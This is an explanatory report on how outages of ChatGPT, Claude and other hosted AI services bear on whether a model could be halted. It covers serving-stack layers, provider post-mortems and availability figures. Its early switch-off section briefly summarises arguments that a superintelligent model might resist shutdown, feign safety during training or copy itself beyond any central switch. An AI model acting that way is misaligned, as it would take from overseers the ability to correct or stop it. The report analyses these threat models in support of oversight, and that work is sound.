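# What major outages of ChatGPT, Claude and other AI services show about halting a model

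## Background: switching off a hosted model, and why an outage is informative

On the morning of 3 September 2026, some users of the AI assistants ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Grok (SpaceXAI) lost access at about the same time. Service returned over the next several hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Outages of one assistant are common, as Walker (2026) noted that day in *Widespread AI outage underway*, but it is unusual for three to fail at once.

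All three assistants run on hosted models, which are AI models that users reach over the internet, on servers controlled by the provider or a cloud partner. A fault on those servers can stop a model for most of its users at once, without anyone having decided to stop it. Outages therefore provide evidence about whether anyone could stop a model if it had to be stopped, and how that would affect the people and businesses that use it. People have mostly argued about these questions in the abstract.

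### The switch-off objection and two replies

In 1951, the computer scientist Alan Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though he took little comfort from the idea. Slides in Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017) reproduce the passage. In a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell reported that "we can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common response among AI researchers to warnings about superintelligent machines. People still make this argument. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that people will "always have something to stop them".

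The objection is that a model can act only while computers run it, and people own those computers and can stop them, so they would stop a model that turned out to be dangerous before the harm grew large. This reasoning looks strong for a hosted model, because the user has no copy and the provider owns or rents every machine involved.

One reply is that there may be no single switch. Axios grants that companies could turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". The law paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a superintelligent system copies itself across the internet until no central switch remains. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, graded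 the measures that a coordinated halt might need by how ready the technology is. Controls at data centres, including kill switches for chips, received the highest grade, and controls on consumer computers the lowest. They write that once a powerful model's weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, reach the public or malicious actors, preventing their use becomes "very challenging".

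These are different claims, and outages are more relevant to one than the other. The point about many servers is weaker for a hosted model than it sounds, because a model running on thousands of machines may still have something close to one switch if one company directs them all. The point about copies concerns weights that have left the provider's control, which a fault at the provider does not affect. Another question is who may use a switch. In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for a "last-resort power" for the state to use against rogue AI. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*).

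The dependence reply is that people could switch an AI system off but might rely on it too heavily to do so. Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) quotes an early version by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but saw some merit in his reasoning on this point. In the quoted passage, people let machines make more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions become too complex for people to take back and "turning them off would amount to suicide". The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more briefly in a 2015 talk (transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*). He said that switching a system off is not so easy once people have grown dependent on it, and asked where one would find the off switch to the internet.

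*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies the argument to power grids, communication networks and the financial system. It also quotes legislative text under which a developer that orders a full shutdown must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. That text treats dependence as a risk to weigh when ordering a halt, rather than as something that makes a halt impossible.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the version of the argument that an outage could come closest to testing. An organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper does not treat this as inevitable, because independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed transitions can all reduce the harm from an interruption. On this view dependence is a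 matter of degree, and one can ask how much a hospital or a software team loses in an hour without its model, and whether the hourly loss grows as the stop goes on or shrinks as people find other ways to work.

Outages are not evidence for or against some other replies. Russell's own reply is that a superintelligent machine would foresee being switched off and try to prevent it, since it cannot reach its objective once it is off. Dahlgren's blog post *Just switch it off* adds that users must first realise that a model is dangerous, and that a model might appear safe during training to avoid being turned off. When a server fails by accident, nobody has had to detect a threat and no model has been trying to keep itself running.

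### One request, layer by layer

Several layers of equipment and software, together called the serving stack, stand between a user and a model. The effects of a fault depend a good deal on which layer it occurs in. Suppose someone types a question into a chat window and presses return.

The question goes first to the network edge, where computers, often those of a separate company, filter out hostile traffic and pass the rest on to the provider. When the edge fails, the page may not load, or the user may see an error page from the network company. Other websites that rely on the same company are likely to fail too. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the November 2025 failure of Cloudflare, one of the largest such companies, which disrupted ChatGPT and other services worldwide. The machines that run the model can work normally during such a failure,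 but too few requests reach them.

The next stage is login, where the provider checks who is asking. A fault here blocks new sign-ins, but people who signed in earlier can often carry on. Other companies' software can often keep working too, because it reaches the model through an API (the interface through which programs send requests) and identifies itself with a key instead of a password. A person locked out of the website may therefore think the whole service is down while the model is still responding to programs.

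The service then has to send the request to a machine that can run the model. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes how this works on a platform at Microsoft. A gateway receives the request. A load balancer checks which machines are healthy and how much spare capacity their GPUs (the chips that do the model's arithmetic) have, then groups requests into batches and sends them on. If this routing goes wrong, requests go to machines that cannot serve them, or to no machine at all. The user sees the application open normally, then gets an error message or waits for an answer that never arrives. Another user whose requests take a different route may notice nothing.

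The model server comes last. It runs software called an inference engine, which loads the weights into memory and computes the answer piece by piece. If the engine runs out of memory or crashes, the answer arrives slowly, stops partway or never arrives. The fault may affect only one model, in which case the user can pick another from the menu.

Programs that call the API receive a numbered error code. A 500 means that something failed inside the service, a 503 that the service is unavailable, a 429 that too many requests have come in, and a 408 or 504 that the request timed out. The codes are only a rough guide to which layer is at fault. A 500 may come from a broken engine, but Ranganathan and colleagues also read it as a sign of poor monitoring, which let requests keep going to an engine that could not serve them.

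Alongside this path is the control plane, the systems that configure and direct the machines. On the platform that Ranganathan and colleagues describe, it manages each model's settings, traffic routing, load-balancing rules and engine deployment. The control plane doesn't answer users' questions, but one wrong setting there can reach many healthy machines, so it is the nearest thing a hosted model has to a central switch.

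Designers of deliberate off switches have also chosen different layers. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that stops an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through other software) by blocking the credentials it needs. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. At the hardware layer, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid authorisation.

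The failures described above leave the model's weights, which are files in storage, untouched. Each model server works from a copy in its memory. A crash erases that copy, but a restarted server loads it again from the files. A server can also load a bad set of weights, which Ranganathan and colleagues list among configuration failures, and the fix is presumably to load a good set. Dahlgren takes "switching off" to mean deleting the weights so that nobody can deploy the model, whereas an outage only interrupts the model's use.

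### Measuring an outage

An outage is an unplanned period in which all requests to a service fail (a full outage) or some of them do (a partial outage). Providers often report "elevated error rates" on their status pages, which usually means a partial outage. Time to recovery is the time from the first failures until normal service returns.

Availability is the share of time in which a service works, usually as a percentage. Over a 30-day month, 99.9% availability leaves room for about 43 minutes of failure, and 99% for a little over seven hours. Partial outages complicate the sum. One way to count them is to weight each by the share of requests that failed:

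availability = 1 − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …) / T

where d is the length of each outage, f the fraction of requests that failed during it, and T the whole period. An hour in which one request in ten fails then counts as six minutes. A provider that ignored small error rates would count it as zero, and a strict customer might count the full hour, so two published percentages may not be comparable. Nor does the figure distinguish a single stop of 43 minutes from 43 stops of a minute each, which would be very different events for a team that had to work through them.

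### Why an outage is close to an experiment

Researchers have mostly studied how people use language models while the models were available. Oh and colleagues see this as a gap and cite the scholar Susan Leigh Star's argument that people often see the true nature and scale of a technology only when it breaks down. Someone who uses an assistant twenty times a day may not be able to say which of those uses mattered.

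The cleanest way to measure the effect of losing a model would be to cut off a random half of its users without warning and compare them with the rest, but few providers would agree to that. An outage can serve as the next best thing, a natural experiment, which is an event outside the researcher's control that changes conditions almost as if at random, so that its effects can be measured. Suppose a support desk loses its AI assistant at 10:15. A researcher can compare the desk's work before and after 10:15, then subtract any change over the same period at a similar desk that doesn't use an AI assistant. The result is an estimate of the effect of losing the assistant.

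The comparison works because outages usually come without warning, so users cannot change their habits or move urgent work to the day before. The cause is also mostly unrelated to what users are doing. For example, a bad routing rule takes effect whether or not a particular student has an essay due.

Heavy demand can itself cause an outage. Ranganathan and colleagues include shortages of computing capacity and exhausted resources in their catalogue of causes. These outages happen when the service is busiest and its users probably have more to do than usual. A researcher who compares such an outage with an average hour will confuse the effect of losing the model with the effect of a busy period. Faulty software updates pose a milder form of the problem, since engineers tend to release updates during working hours. Comparing the outage with the same hour in other weeks helps, but using outages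 with a known cause unrelated to demand helps more.

Users who switch to a rival are another difficulty. They still have AI, so their losses reflect the inconvenience of switching. If enough of them switch, they may also slow the rival down, so its users would no longer be a clean comparison group.

How much a given stop can show about halting a model depends on five properties:

- Scope, meaning which users, products, models and companies the stop reached. A fault that takes down a website but leaves the API running has not stopped the model.
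- Completeness, the share of requests that failed. When one in ten fails, a second click often cures the problem, and nobody learns much about working without the model.
- Duration. People can put off an hour's work until the afternoon. They cannot do that with a month's.
- Warning: whether users knew that the stop was coming and could finish a task, save what they needed or arrange a replacement.
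- Available substitutes, such as a rival model, the same model on another company's servers, older software or a colleague who knows the job. Some downstream products, which call someone else's model in order to work, switch to a substitute automatically (engineers call this failover). Small losses in such a case are evidence that a second model was at hand, and say little about how people would manage with none.

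## Post-mortems: how one fault stops a service and how it is restored

After a serious outage, a provider may publish a post-mortem, its own account of what went wrong and how engineers fixed it. OpenAI posts many of these on its status page. Users see little more than error messages, so post-mortems are the main public evidence of which layer of the serving stack failed first and whether engineers could still control their machines during the outage.

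### How a monitoring tool stopped ChatGPT

On the afternoon of 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT, the API and the video generator Sora, worked badly or not at all for more than four hours. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the cause was a telemetry service that engineers were rolling out to improve reliability. Telemetry software collects measurements of how other systems are running.

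OpenAI runs its products on hundreds of clusters, or groups of machines, and uses software called Kubernetes to manage them. Each cluster has a control plane, which assigns work and keeps track of where each program is running, and a data plane, the machines that do the work, such as running models. Engineers and programs reach the control plane through its API servers. (These belong to Kubernetes and are separate from the API that OpenAI sells to customers.)

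The telemetry service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and each request took more work to answer in a larger cluster. If the work per request is proportional to the number of machines, n, then n machines together create a load proportional to n², so a cluster ten times as large puts a hundred times the load on its control plane. OpenAI gives no formula, but growth of this kind would explain why the change caused no trouble in a test cluster and then overwhelmed the control planes of most of the large clusters. Before the rollout, engineers had checked how much memory and processing power the new service would use, but not how much load it would put on the API servers.

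Running models can mostly continue without a control plane. In OpenAI's clusters, however, the services around the models used DNS, a directory of network addresses, to locate each other, and DNS depended on the control plane. Each machine cached the addresses it had recently looked up, so nothing seemed wrong at first. Over the next 20 minutes these temporary copies expired, and services could no longer reach the other services they needed.

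That delay gave the rollout time to spread. It reached all of OpenAI's clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Pacific time. Alerts went off at 3:13, and by 3:16, when customers first saw errors, engineers had identified the cause. They would normally have reversed the change at once, but removing the telemetry service required access to the control plane, which the service had overloaded. The disruption peaked at 3:40, and the first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after engineers knew what was wrong.

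They tried three remedies in parallel. They shrank clusters so fewer machines sent requests, blocked network access to the administrative API to stop new requests, and gave the API servers more capacity to work through the backlog. This eventually gave them enough control to delete the telemetry service. They also moved users' traffic to healthy clusters where they could. ChatGPT recovered fully at 7:01 and the last of the API models at 7:38, four hours and 22 minutes after the first errors.

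### Faults in the machines and in routing

OpenAI traced the outage of 10 June 2025 to a daily operating system update on the cloud-hosted GPU servers that run its models. The update began causing trouble at 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June. It restarted a program that manages network connections, which conflicted with another program OpenAI had installed. The conflict deleted the servers' routes, the entries that determine where a machine sends its data. A GPU server without routes may be able to compute, but it cannot receive a question or return an answer.

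For about two hours, engineers kept errors to around 5% by spreading requests over the remaining machines. Between 2:00 and 8:00 a.m., the error rate peaked at 35% in ChatGPT and 25% in the API. OpenAI does not explain the increase. One possible reason is that European demand was growing while many servers were still cut off, since 2:00 a.m. in California is mid-morning in London.

At 2:00 a.m. engineers began reinstalling the system on each affected machine from a standard copy. At 6:49 they added an automatic tool to restart the rest. The main API models were working again by 9:40, the whole API by 12:30 p.m. and everything else by 3:00 p.m., more than 15 hours after the first failures. A smaller share of requests failed than in December 2024, but the repair took over three times as long, probably because engineers had to repair many individual machines.

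Routing faults can end much sooner, because the machines stay healthy and engineers only have to restore a setting. OpenAI (2026) reported that a configuration change on 14 July 2026 sent far more of ChatGPT's web traffic than intended to a small part of the available capacity. The machines receiving it overloaded, and affected users could not load the site, sign in or start a session. The disruption began at about 4:39 p.m. Pacific time and lasted about 40 minutes. Engineers reversed the change at 5:18, and service recovered about a minute later.

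OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) describes an even simpler mistake. On 24 June 2025 a wrong routing rule sent requests for chat completions (answers generated for other companies' software) to a service that could not handle them. Most of these requests failed for 13 minutes, until engineers removed the rule.

A faulty change can also affect systems that engineers did not mean to alter. On 9 July 2025 OpenAI deployed bad code to a control-plane cluster that mainly managed low-priority work. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), the cluster also managed some of the models that customers were using. One API model had high error rates for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35, until engineers reversed the change.

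### Claude's two faults on 29 September 2026

Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) is a series of notices that the company posted during an outage, rather than an explanation written afterwards. Arranged by the time of each event, in UTC, it gives this sequence:

- 14:00: Errors begin, according to a later notice.
- 14:21: Anthropic posts its first notice, which covers the Claude apps, the programming tool Claude Code and the office assistant Claude Cowork. It advises that trying again may work.
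- 14:28: Anthropic adds that some API requests are failing too.
- 14:36: Engineers mitigate the first fault, and existing conversations mostly work again. Many users still cannot sign in, start a chat or a Claude Code session, upload files or make purchases, because of a second fault.
- 14:41: Anthropic reports that errors have dropped substantially, but that some sign-ins and some Claude Code and Claude Cowork sessions are still failing.
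- 14:59: Most services are back.
- 15:00: Anthropic attributes the sign-in and session failures to a second fault and asks people who are signed in not to sign out.
- 15:11: Anthropic reports the 14:59 recovery and warns that some messages sent since 14:00 may not have been saved.

Notices of this kind lag behind events. The first came 21 minutes after the errors began, and the warning about signing out came a minute after most services had recovered. Schenck (2026) passed the warning on to Android Authority readers at 15:08 in *Is Claude down for you?*. It would have been useful at 14:40 to anyone who was signed in, because the second fault mainly affected people who needed a new session.

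A user would not expect a temporary stop to leave messages unsaved. An outage leaves the model's weights intact, but the service also has to record continuously what its users are doing, and a fault in that recording can lose work that a restart cannot recover.

### What slows recovery

In the December 2024 outage, the slowest step in recovery was regaining access to the control plane. OpenAI then promised "break-glass" access, an emergency route that would let engineers reach the API servers under any conditions. OpenAI later wrote that recovery from the June 2025 outage took longer because it had no break-glass tool for restoring its GPU servers' network connection. The two gaps were in different layers, so OpenAI may well have kept its earlier promise, but engineers apparently need an emergency route for each layer and may not discover that one is missing until they need it.

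Caches can make an outage worse. They can hide a fault while it spreads, as they did in December 2024. Once they are empty, every program has to look up its information afresh, which puts extra load on systems that are already strained. OpenAI (2026) described a similar build-up of load in the outage of 19 July 2026. Maintenance by a cloud company made one copy of a regional database unavailable, leaving too little capacity for the work. Requests to the database failed, which made caches less effective and sent more requests to the database and other services. Automatic failover moved too little traffic out of the region. Engineers began moving it by hand at 7:46 a.m. Pacific time, 38 minutes after the trouble started, and service was back to normal about 20 minutes later.

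Retries are another source of overload. Most software tries again after an error, which causes harm when millions of programs do it together, though it is sensible for a single program. Suppose a login service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. It fails for a moment, and every program that gets an error tries up to three more times. The service may now receive 3,200 requests a second; in general, r retries can multiply the load by r + 1. If the service could handle 1,000 of these and reject the rest without doing any work on them, it would soon catch up. But an overloaded server often works on requests whose senders have already stopped waiting. It then completes far fewer than 1,000 a second, more programs retry, and the overload can continue long after the original fault has gone.

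ChatGPT had a similar failure on 20 April 2026. A temporary disruption hit a service that authorises ChatGPT requests and had too little spare capacity, and retries, caching and routing then "amplified the overload" (OpenAI, 2026). Some users also had to log in again, which presumably added to the load on the same systems. OpenAI's planned fixes include preventing such failures from triggering unnecessary logins. Engineers ended the outage by reversing changes that were increasing traffic, gradually moving requests to healthier machines and making caches last longer, so that fewer checks reached the overloaded service. Login recovered after about an hour and all of ChatGPT after an hour and 42 minutes.

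OpenAI also promised better load shedding and better circuit breakers. Load shedding refuses some requests early so that the rest succeed. Circuit breakers temporarily stop programs from calling a failing service. Both deliberately turn some users away to keep the service from failing for everyone.

This type of overload can also happen when no program is retrying failed requests. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 2 June 2026 a new configuration made one internal service open connection after connection to a shared component. ChatGPT logins and conversations began to fail, and API answers were slow to start. The programming tool Codex lost contact with the system that counts each customer's requests, and wrongly rejected work with a 429, the code for too many requests. A developer who believed the 429 would have looked for the fault in their own program.

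For these reasons, engineers usually restore a large service in stages. In December 2024, after they had regained control of some clusters, many services tried at once to download what they needed to start. The downloads used up the available capacity, and some clusters stayed unhealthy until engineers intervened again. A staged recovery can also reach some customers much later than others. An earlier outage began at 10:20 a.m. Pacific time on 25 November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API* (2024). ChatGPT was mostly back by 11:55 a.m., but some people on the free plan waited until 1:20 p.m. Most API customers had normal service by 1:30 p.m. and the last of them by 3:45 p.m. More than four and a half hours into the outage, engineers had a fix in place for every API model except one older version of GPT-4.

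### Which layers can stop everything

Of these faults, only the one in December 2024 severely affected every OpenAI product, and it did so through the control plane. A fault in authentication, the checking of identities, came close on 21 November of an earlier year (OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* gives the date without the year). Maintenance on a database knocked out both copies that an authentication service read from. At the peak, 75% of ChatGPT requests failed. Engineers tried and failed several times to revive the copies or start replacements in other regions. The outage lasted about three and a half hours, until OpenAI and its database provider brought two new copies into service.

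That fault spread so far because the same service checked both people signing in and OpenAI's own programs contacting each other. A fault cuts off every user of a hosted model only if it hits something that every request needs, so faults that affect only sign-in are much milder. On 21 July 2026 a database restart blocked new logins to ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's developer site for about 20 minutes, and a second restart that afternoon blocked them for ten. OpenAI (2026) reported that people who had already signed in could keep using ChatGPT and that the models kept answering API requests. Anthropic had a sign-in problem on 13 November 2026, and *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, and platform.claude.com* (2026) lists the Claude apps but not the API among the affected products.

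Many components can each stop the service by failing. If a request must pass through five layers, each of which works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others, the whole chain works 0.999⁵ of the time, or about 99.5%, so it is down about five times as often as any single layer. Breaking one layer is enough to interrupt the service, but restoring it requires all five to work at once, with enough capacity for the returning traffic.

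In the December 2024 rollout, a single change reached hundreds of clusters around the world within 29 minutes. An instruction to stop serving a model could presumably spread the same way, which would give OpenAI something close to a single off switch. This evidence covers only OpenAI's own systems, not copies of a model that another company hosts.

### Whether engineers stayed in control

Engineers sometimes lost control of processes they had started. In December 2024, they could not control the affected clusters through Kubernetes for more than an hour. This lockout delayed the repair and would also have prevented an orderly shutdown by the usual route. They could still use cruder methods, blocking network access and resizing clusters, and similar measures could probably have kept users away from the models if that had been the aim.

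Automation can also undo a decision. OpenAI (2026) reported that early on 25 July 2026, a new configuration stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, and requests failed across ChatGPT, the API and Codex. Engineers restored the old configuration by about 2:50 a.m. Pacific time and tried to block the new one, but the block failed because of a bug. An automatic deployment reinstalled the bad configuration, and the failures began again at 4:24 a.m. Engineers had to reverse the change again and apply the correct block. A model that someone had deliberately switched off could return in the same way if the order to keep it off had a similar defect. Large computing systems rely on automation to restart failed programs, so anyone who wants a program to stay off has to change the instructions that the automation follows.

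Other companies hold some of the controls. On 23 July 2026, an infrastructure provider that OpenAI does not name was doing routine network maintenance when its maintenance system extended the work to more equipment than intended. Traffic into and out of one region broke down. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own engineers began moving traffic elsewhere after about an hour, but the provider had to reverse the maintenance. After a partial recovery, the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic activated in other regions and blocked traffic there. OpenAI had to ask the provider to lift them, and the whole disruption lasted almost seven hours. A provider also caused the database restarts two days earlier, the second of which was automatic. This dependence could help with a halt, because a company that supplies the network or the machines can interrupt a model without the developer's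 help. The interruption might not stop the whole model, since the developer may be able to move traffic elsewhere, as OpenAI did in July.

A stop of this kind is also cruder than an orderly shutdown. The GPU servers that lost their network connections in June 2025 could no longer answer anyone, but OpenAI does not report that they stopped running. An orderly shutdown would mean ending the programs that run the model and making sure that nothing restarts them. Companies can do this when they choose, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT on 20 March 2023.

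The changes providers make after an outage can also make a model harder to halt. After the December 2024 outage, OpenAI planned to make its data plane survive longer without a control plane, so that models would keep answering while engineers repaired the fault. A model on such a system would also keep answering for longer if its operators lost control of it for some other reason. OpenAI also planned to introduce changes in stages and, after the routing error of July 2026, to limit how much traffic can move at once and ask engineers to confirm large changes. These measures slow down mistakes, but they would also slow down an urgent halt unless engineers could bypass them, perhaps through break-glass access.

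### What companies leave out

Companies decide which outages to explain and how much to disclose. Anthropic's post-mortem for errors in two Claude models on 26 and 27 March 2026 is three sentences long (reproduced by the outage-tracking service Pingoru, 2026). Anthropic attributed the errors to a slow network between parts of its serving stack and wrote that it had moved the work to healthy machines, but did not explain what had slowed the network. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026) covers an incident on 6 May 2026 that affected the Claude apps and the API. It records that engineers identified the problem within half an hour and resolved it within an hour and a half, but does not describe the problem.

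The first notices about an outage rarely give a cause, and a fuller account does not always follow quickly. OpenAI's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT* (2026) began on 30 November 2026 with a list of failing features. Updates collected in APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 30, 2026* (2026) show that engineers had reduced the errors 26 minutes later, still without giving a cause. On 29 September, after Anthropic had marked the Claude outage as resolved, NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026) noted that the company had not published a detailed cause. NoCrash, which sells outage alerts, dated the incident from 14:23 to 16:27 UTC. Anthropic's notices placed most of the disruption between 14:00 and 14:59.

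The outages described in detail are probably not typical. A company can write a detailed account only if it has found the cause, and it may be more willing to publish one if it has a remedy to announce. The long post-mortems may therefore give too optimistic a picture of how often engineers recognise a fault within minutes, as they did in December 2024.

Even the long post-mortems contain few numbers. OpenAI gave no peak error rate for the December 2024 outage, the most complete of the group, and wrote only that availability "temporarily dropped" on 14 July 2026. When it does publish an error rate, it is hard to work out how many people were affected. If 35% of requests fail and users keep trying, more than 35% of users may see an error, but fewer than 35% may be unable to get an answer.

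Outsiders can check only part of OpenAI's account of the June 2025 outage. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring firm, noted that the outage had lasted too long for heavy demand alone to explain it, and that the slow responses and errors suggested a shortage of capacity. OpenAI's account fits both observations. But outside measurements could not have shown the cause OpenAI reported, an operating-system update that cut off the GPU servers.

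These accounts seldom describe what the models were doing, which is their most important gap for the question of halting a model. An exception is the account of 21 July 2026, in which OpenAI stated that the models were still running normally. For December 2024, OpenAI published the minute at which each product recovered, but not how many servers still had a working model in memory while nobody could reach it.

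## Outage records: how often services fail, how completely and for how long

In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected every incident report that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published through August 2024. Only about 6% of the more than 500 reports included a post-mortem, so measuring how often and how badly services fail requires counting the incidents without one too.

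Researchers have used three kinds of outage record. A provider's status page lists the faults the provider admits. Downdetector, a website run by the measurement company Ookla, counts complaints from users. Internal incident logs list the faults a company's engineers had to deal with, including minor ones few customers noticed.

### Availability on status pages

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their availability over a rolling window of 90 days, or 2,160 hours. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reported availability of about 99.05% for the Claude API over the 90 days to late April 2026, and called this substandard for a business service. The missing 0.95% is about 20.5 hours. The three largest cloud companies averaged about 99.97% in 2024, or roughly two and a half hours of failure in a year, according to Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains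 a big problem*.

Anthropic's uptime figures later improved, with claude.ai, its chat website, at 98.82% on 10 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and 99.36% by 26 August (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI reported a higher figure, 99.91%, for ChatGPT between December 2025 and March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* compared the two companies in early September. The table converts each percentage into hours lost per 90 days.

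| Window | Chat product | API | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to March 2026 | ChatGPT 99.91% (1.9 h) | OpenAI 99.99% (0.2 h) | OpenAI |
| 90 days to late April 2026 | | Claude 99.05% (20.5 h) | Uptime Institute |
| 90 days to 10 June 2026 | claude.ai 98.82% (25.5 h) | Claude 99.17% (17.9 h) | Anthropic |
| 90 days to 26 August 2026 | claude.ai 99.36% (13.8 h) | Claude 99.46% (11.7 h) | Anthropic |
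| 90 days to 4 September 2026 | claude.ai 99.40% (13.0 h) | Claude 99.50% (10.8 h) | Notebookcheck |
| 90 days to 4 September 2026 | ChatGPT 99.64% (7.8 h) | OpenAI 99.94% (1.3 h) | Notebookcheck |

These are not hours in which nobody could use the service. Chu and colleagues describe the usual method, in which a minute of partial outage counts as 0.3 of a minute:

scaled outage time = major outage time + 0.3 × partial outage time

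An outage is major if most users experience it and partial if a smaller share do. A partial outage has a weight of 0.3 whether 2% or 40% of requests fail. If Anthropic calculates its percentage this way, the 20.5 hours could represent 20.5 hours of major outage, about 68 hours of partial outage, or some mixture. Partial outages probably make up a large share, since all 25 outages of Anthropic's API that Chu and colleagues recorded up to August 2024 were partial.

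Providers also decide which faults count as outages. On 4 September, Notebookcheck found Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, listed with 100% uptime for the previous 90 days. But OpenAI had logged errors in four Codex components the day before, and Codex requests had failed during the outage of 25 July. OpenAI presumably classed these faults as "degraded performance", which does not lower the uptime percentage.

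Some outside trackers instead overstate downtime. Pulsetic, a monitoring company, gave ChatGPT a 90-day uptime of 73.41% and Claude 79.85% in November 2026. Figures this low make sense only if a minor fault counts as a full outage for as long as its incident report stays open. In one minor fault from the November log of Anthropic (2026), some people could not use their Apple accounts to sign in to Claude's iPhone app for 66 hours. It mainly affected new accounts, and new users could sign up with Google or email instead. Counted as a full outage, this fault alone would lower Claude's 90-day uptime by about 3 percentage points, though it kept hardly anyone from using Claude.

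Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) gives the share of hours in which OpenAI had any incident open, which was 58% in July 2026 and 9% in August. For claude.ai, Pingoru (2026) recorded 51% in June and 1% in September. Such large swings probably reflect how long a few minor reports stayed open more than how well the models were working.

The delay before a provider's first notice of an outage varies. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which draws on user reports and social media posts, put it at 15, 28 and 39 minutes from the start of complaints for three ChatGPT outages in July and August 2026. For a Claude outage on 29 July, the delay was three minutes, according to Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?*. Status pages can also fail, as Anthropic's did on 14 August, when an invalid certificate kept users from reaching it for several hours.

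A provider may also leave a fault off its status page. Info-Tech Research Group noted that Google's public history for its Gemini assistant lists no incident on 3 September 2026, despite a sharp rise in complaints and reports of API failures that day. IsDown's *OpenAI ChatGPT vs Claude* warns that a service may list more incidents because it is more open rather than less reliable. Similarly, one company's count could fall because its engineering improved or because it became stricter about what to post.

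### Complaints and the growth in users

Downdetector collects problem reports from users, so its data does not depend on what a provider admits. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026) summarises a study in which Luke Kehoe, an analyst at Ookla, examined 3.7 million such reports from US users. The reports covered the 471 days from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026 and concerned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the cloud platforms Amazon AWS and Microsoft Azure.

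Kehoe counted a day as a "high-signal disruption day" for a service if it received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The four AI assistants had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

By this measure, Claude was disrupted on 43% of the days in the quarter. But growth in users can push a service over the threshold without any change in its reliability. If one user in 10,000 complains on an ordinary day, a service with 100,000 users receives ten reports a day. If it grows to 1.5 million users, it receives 150, which is more than ten times the old median. If the median covers the whole 471 days and the growth comes late in that period, ordinary days start to count as disruptions.

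Claude had almost no Downdetector reports in early 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. In March 2026 it averaged 2,830 a day, three times February's figure.

The same rule sets a very high threshold for ChatGPT. nocode.tech reported that ChatGPT's median fell from 2,157 reports a day in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026, while OpenAI's products reached more than 900 million weekly users. A median in that range puts the threshold between 11,660 and 21,570 reports. ChatGPT far exceeded that on 4 February 2026, with 55,039 reports. But a day with 10,000 reports about ChatGPT would not count as a disruption, while a day with far fewer about Claude could. Claude's 39 disruption days and ChatGPT's two therefore cannot show which service was more reliable.

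Growth in users probably does not explain the whole rise. In Chu and colleagues' data, Anthropic's API was unavailable 0.08% of the time on average between July 2023 and August 2024. In the 90 days to late April 2026 it was unavailable 0.95% of the time, about twelve times as much if both figures were calculated with the same weights. A percentage of time does not depend directly on the number of users, so this is better evidence that Claude became less reliable. The other three assistants together had 12 disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, compared with at most six in the same quarter of 2025. Seven of the 12 were Gemini's, and Gemini was also growing fast.

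Growth can also cause real failures by overloading a service. Venkat Venkataramani, who runs application infrastructure at OpenAI, told Runtime that the rate of growth was the biggest overall challenge. More users can therefore mean both more faults and more complaints about each fault, and Kehoe's rule does not separate the two effects. Comparing each day with the median of the preceding few weeks would remove much of the effect of more complaints per fault.

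Complaints are also a poor guide to how serious a fault is. On 3 September 2026, reports about ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 and reports about Claude at roughly 1,400, according to Notebookcheck, although Anthropic's main incident lasted almost an hour longer than OpenAI's. Complaints come from people, so a fault that affects only the API, which programs call, may produce very few. The number of complaints also depends on when people use a product. Reports about Copilot, which many people use at work, cluster on weekdays.

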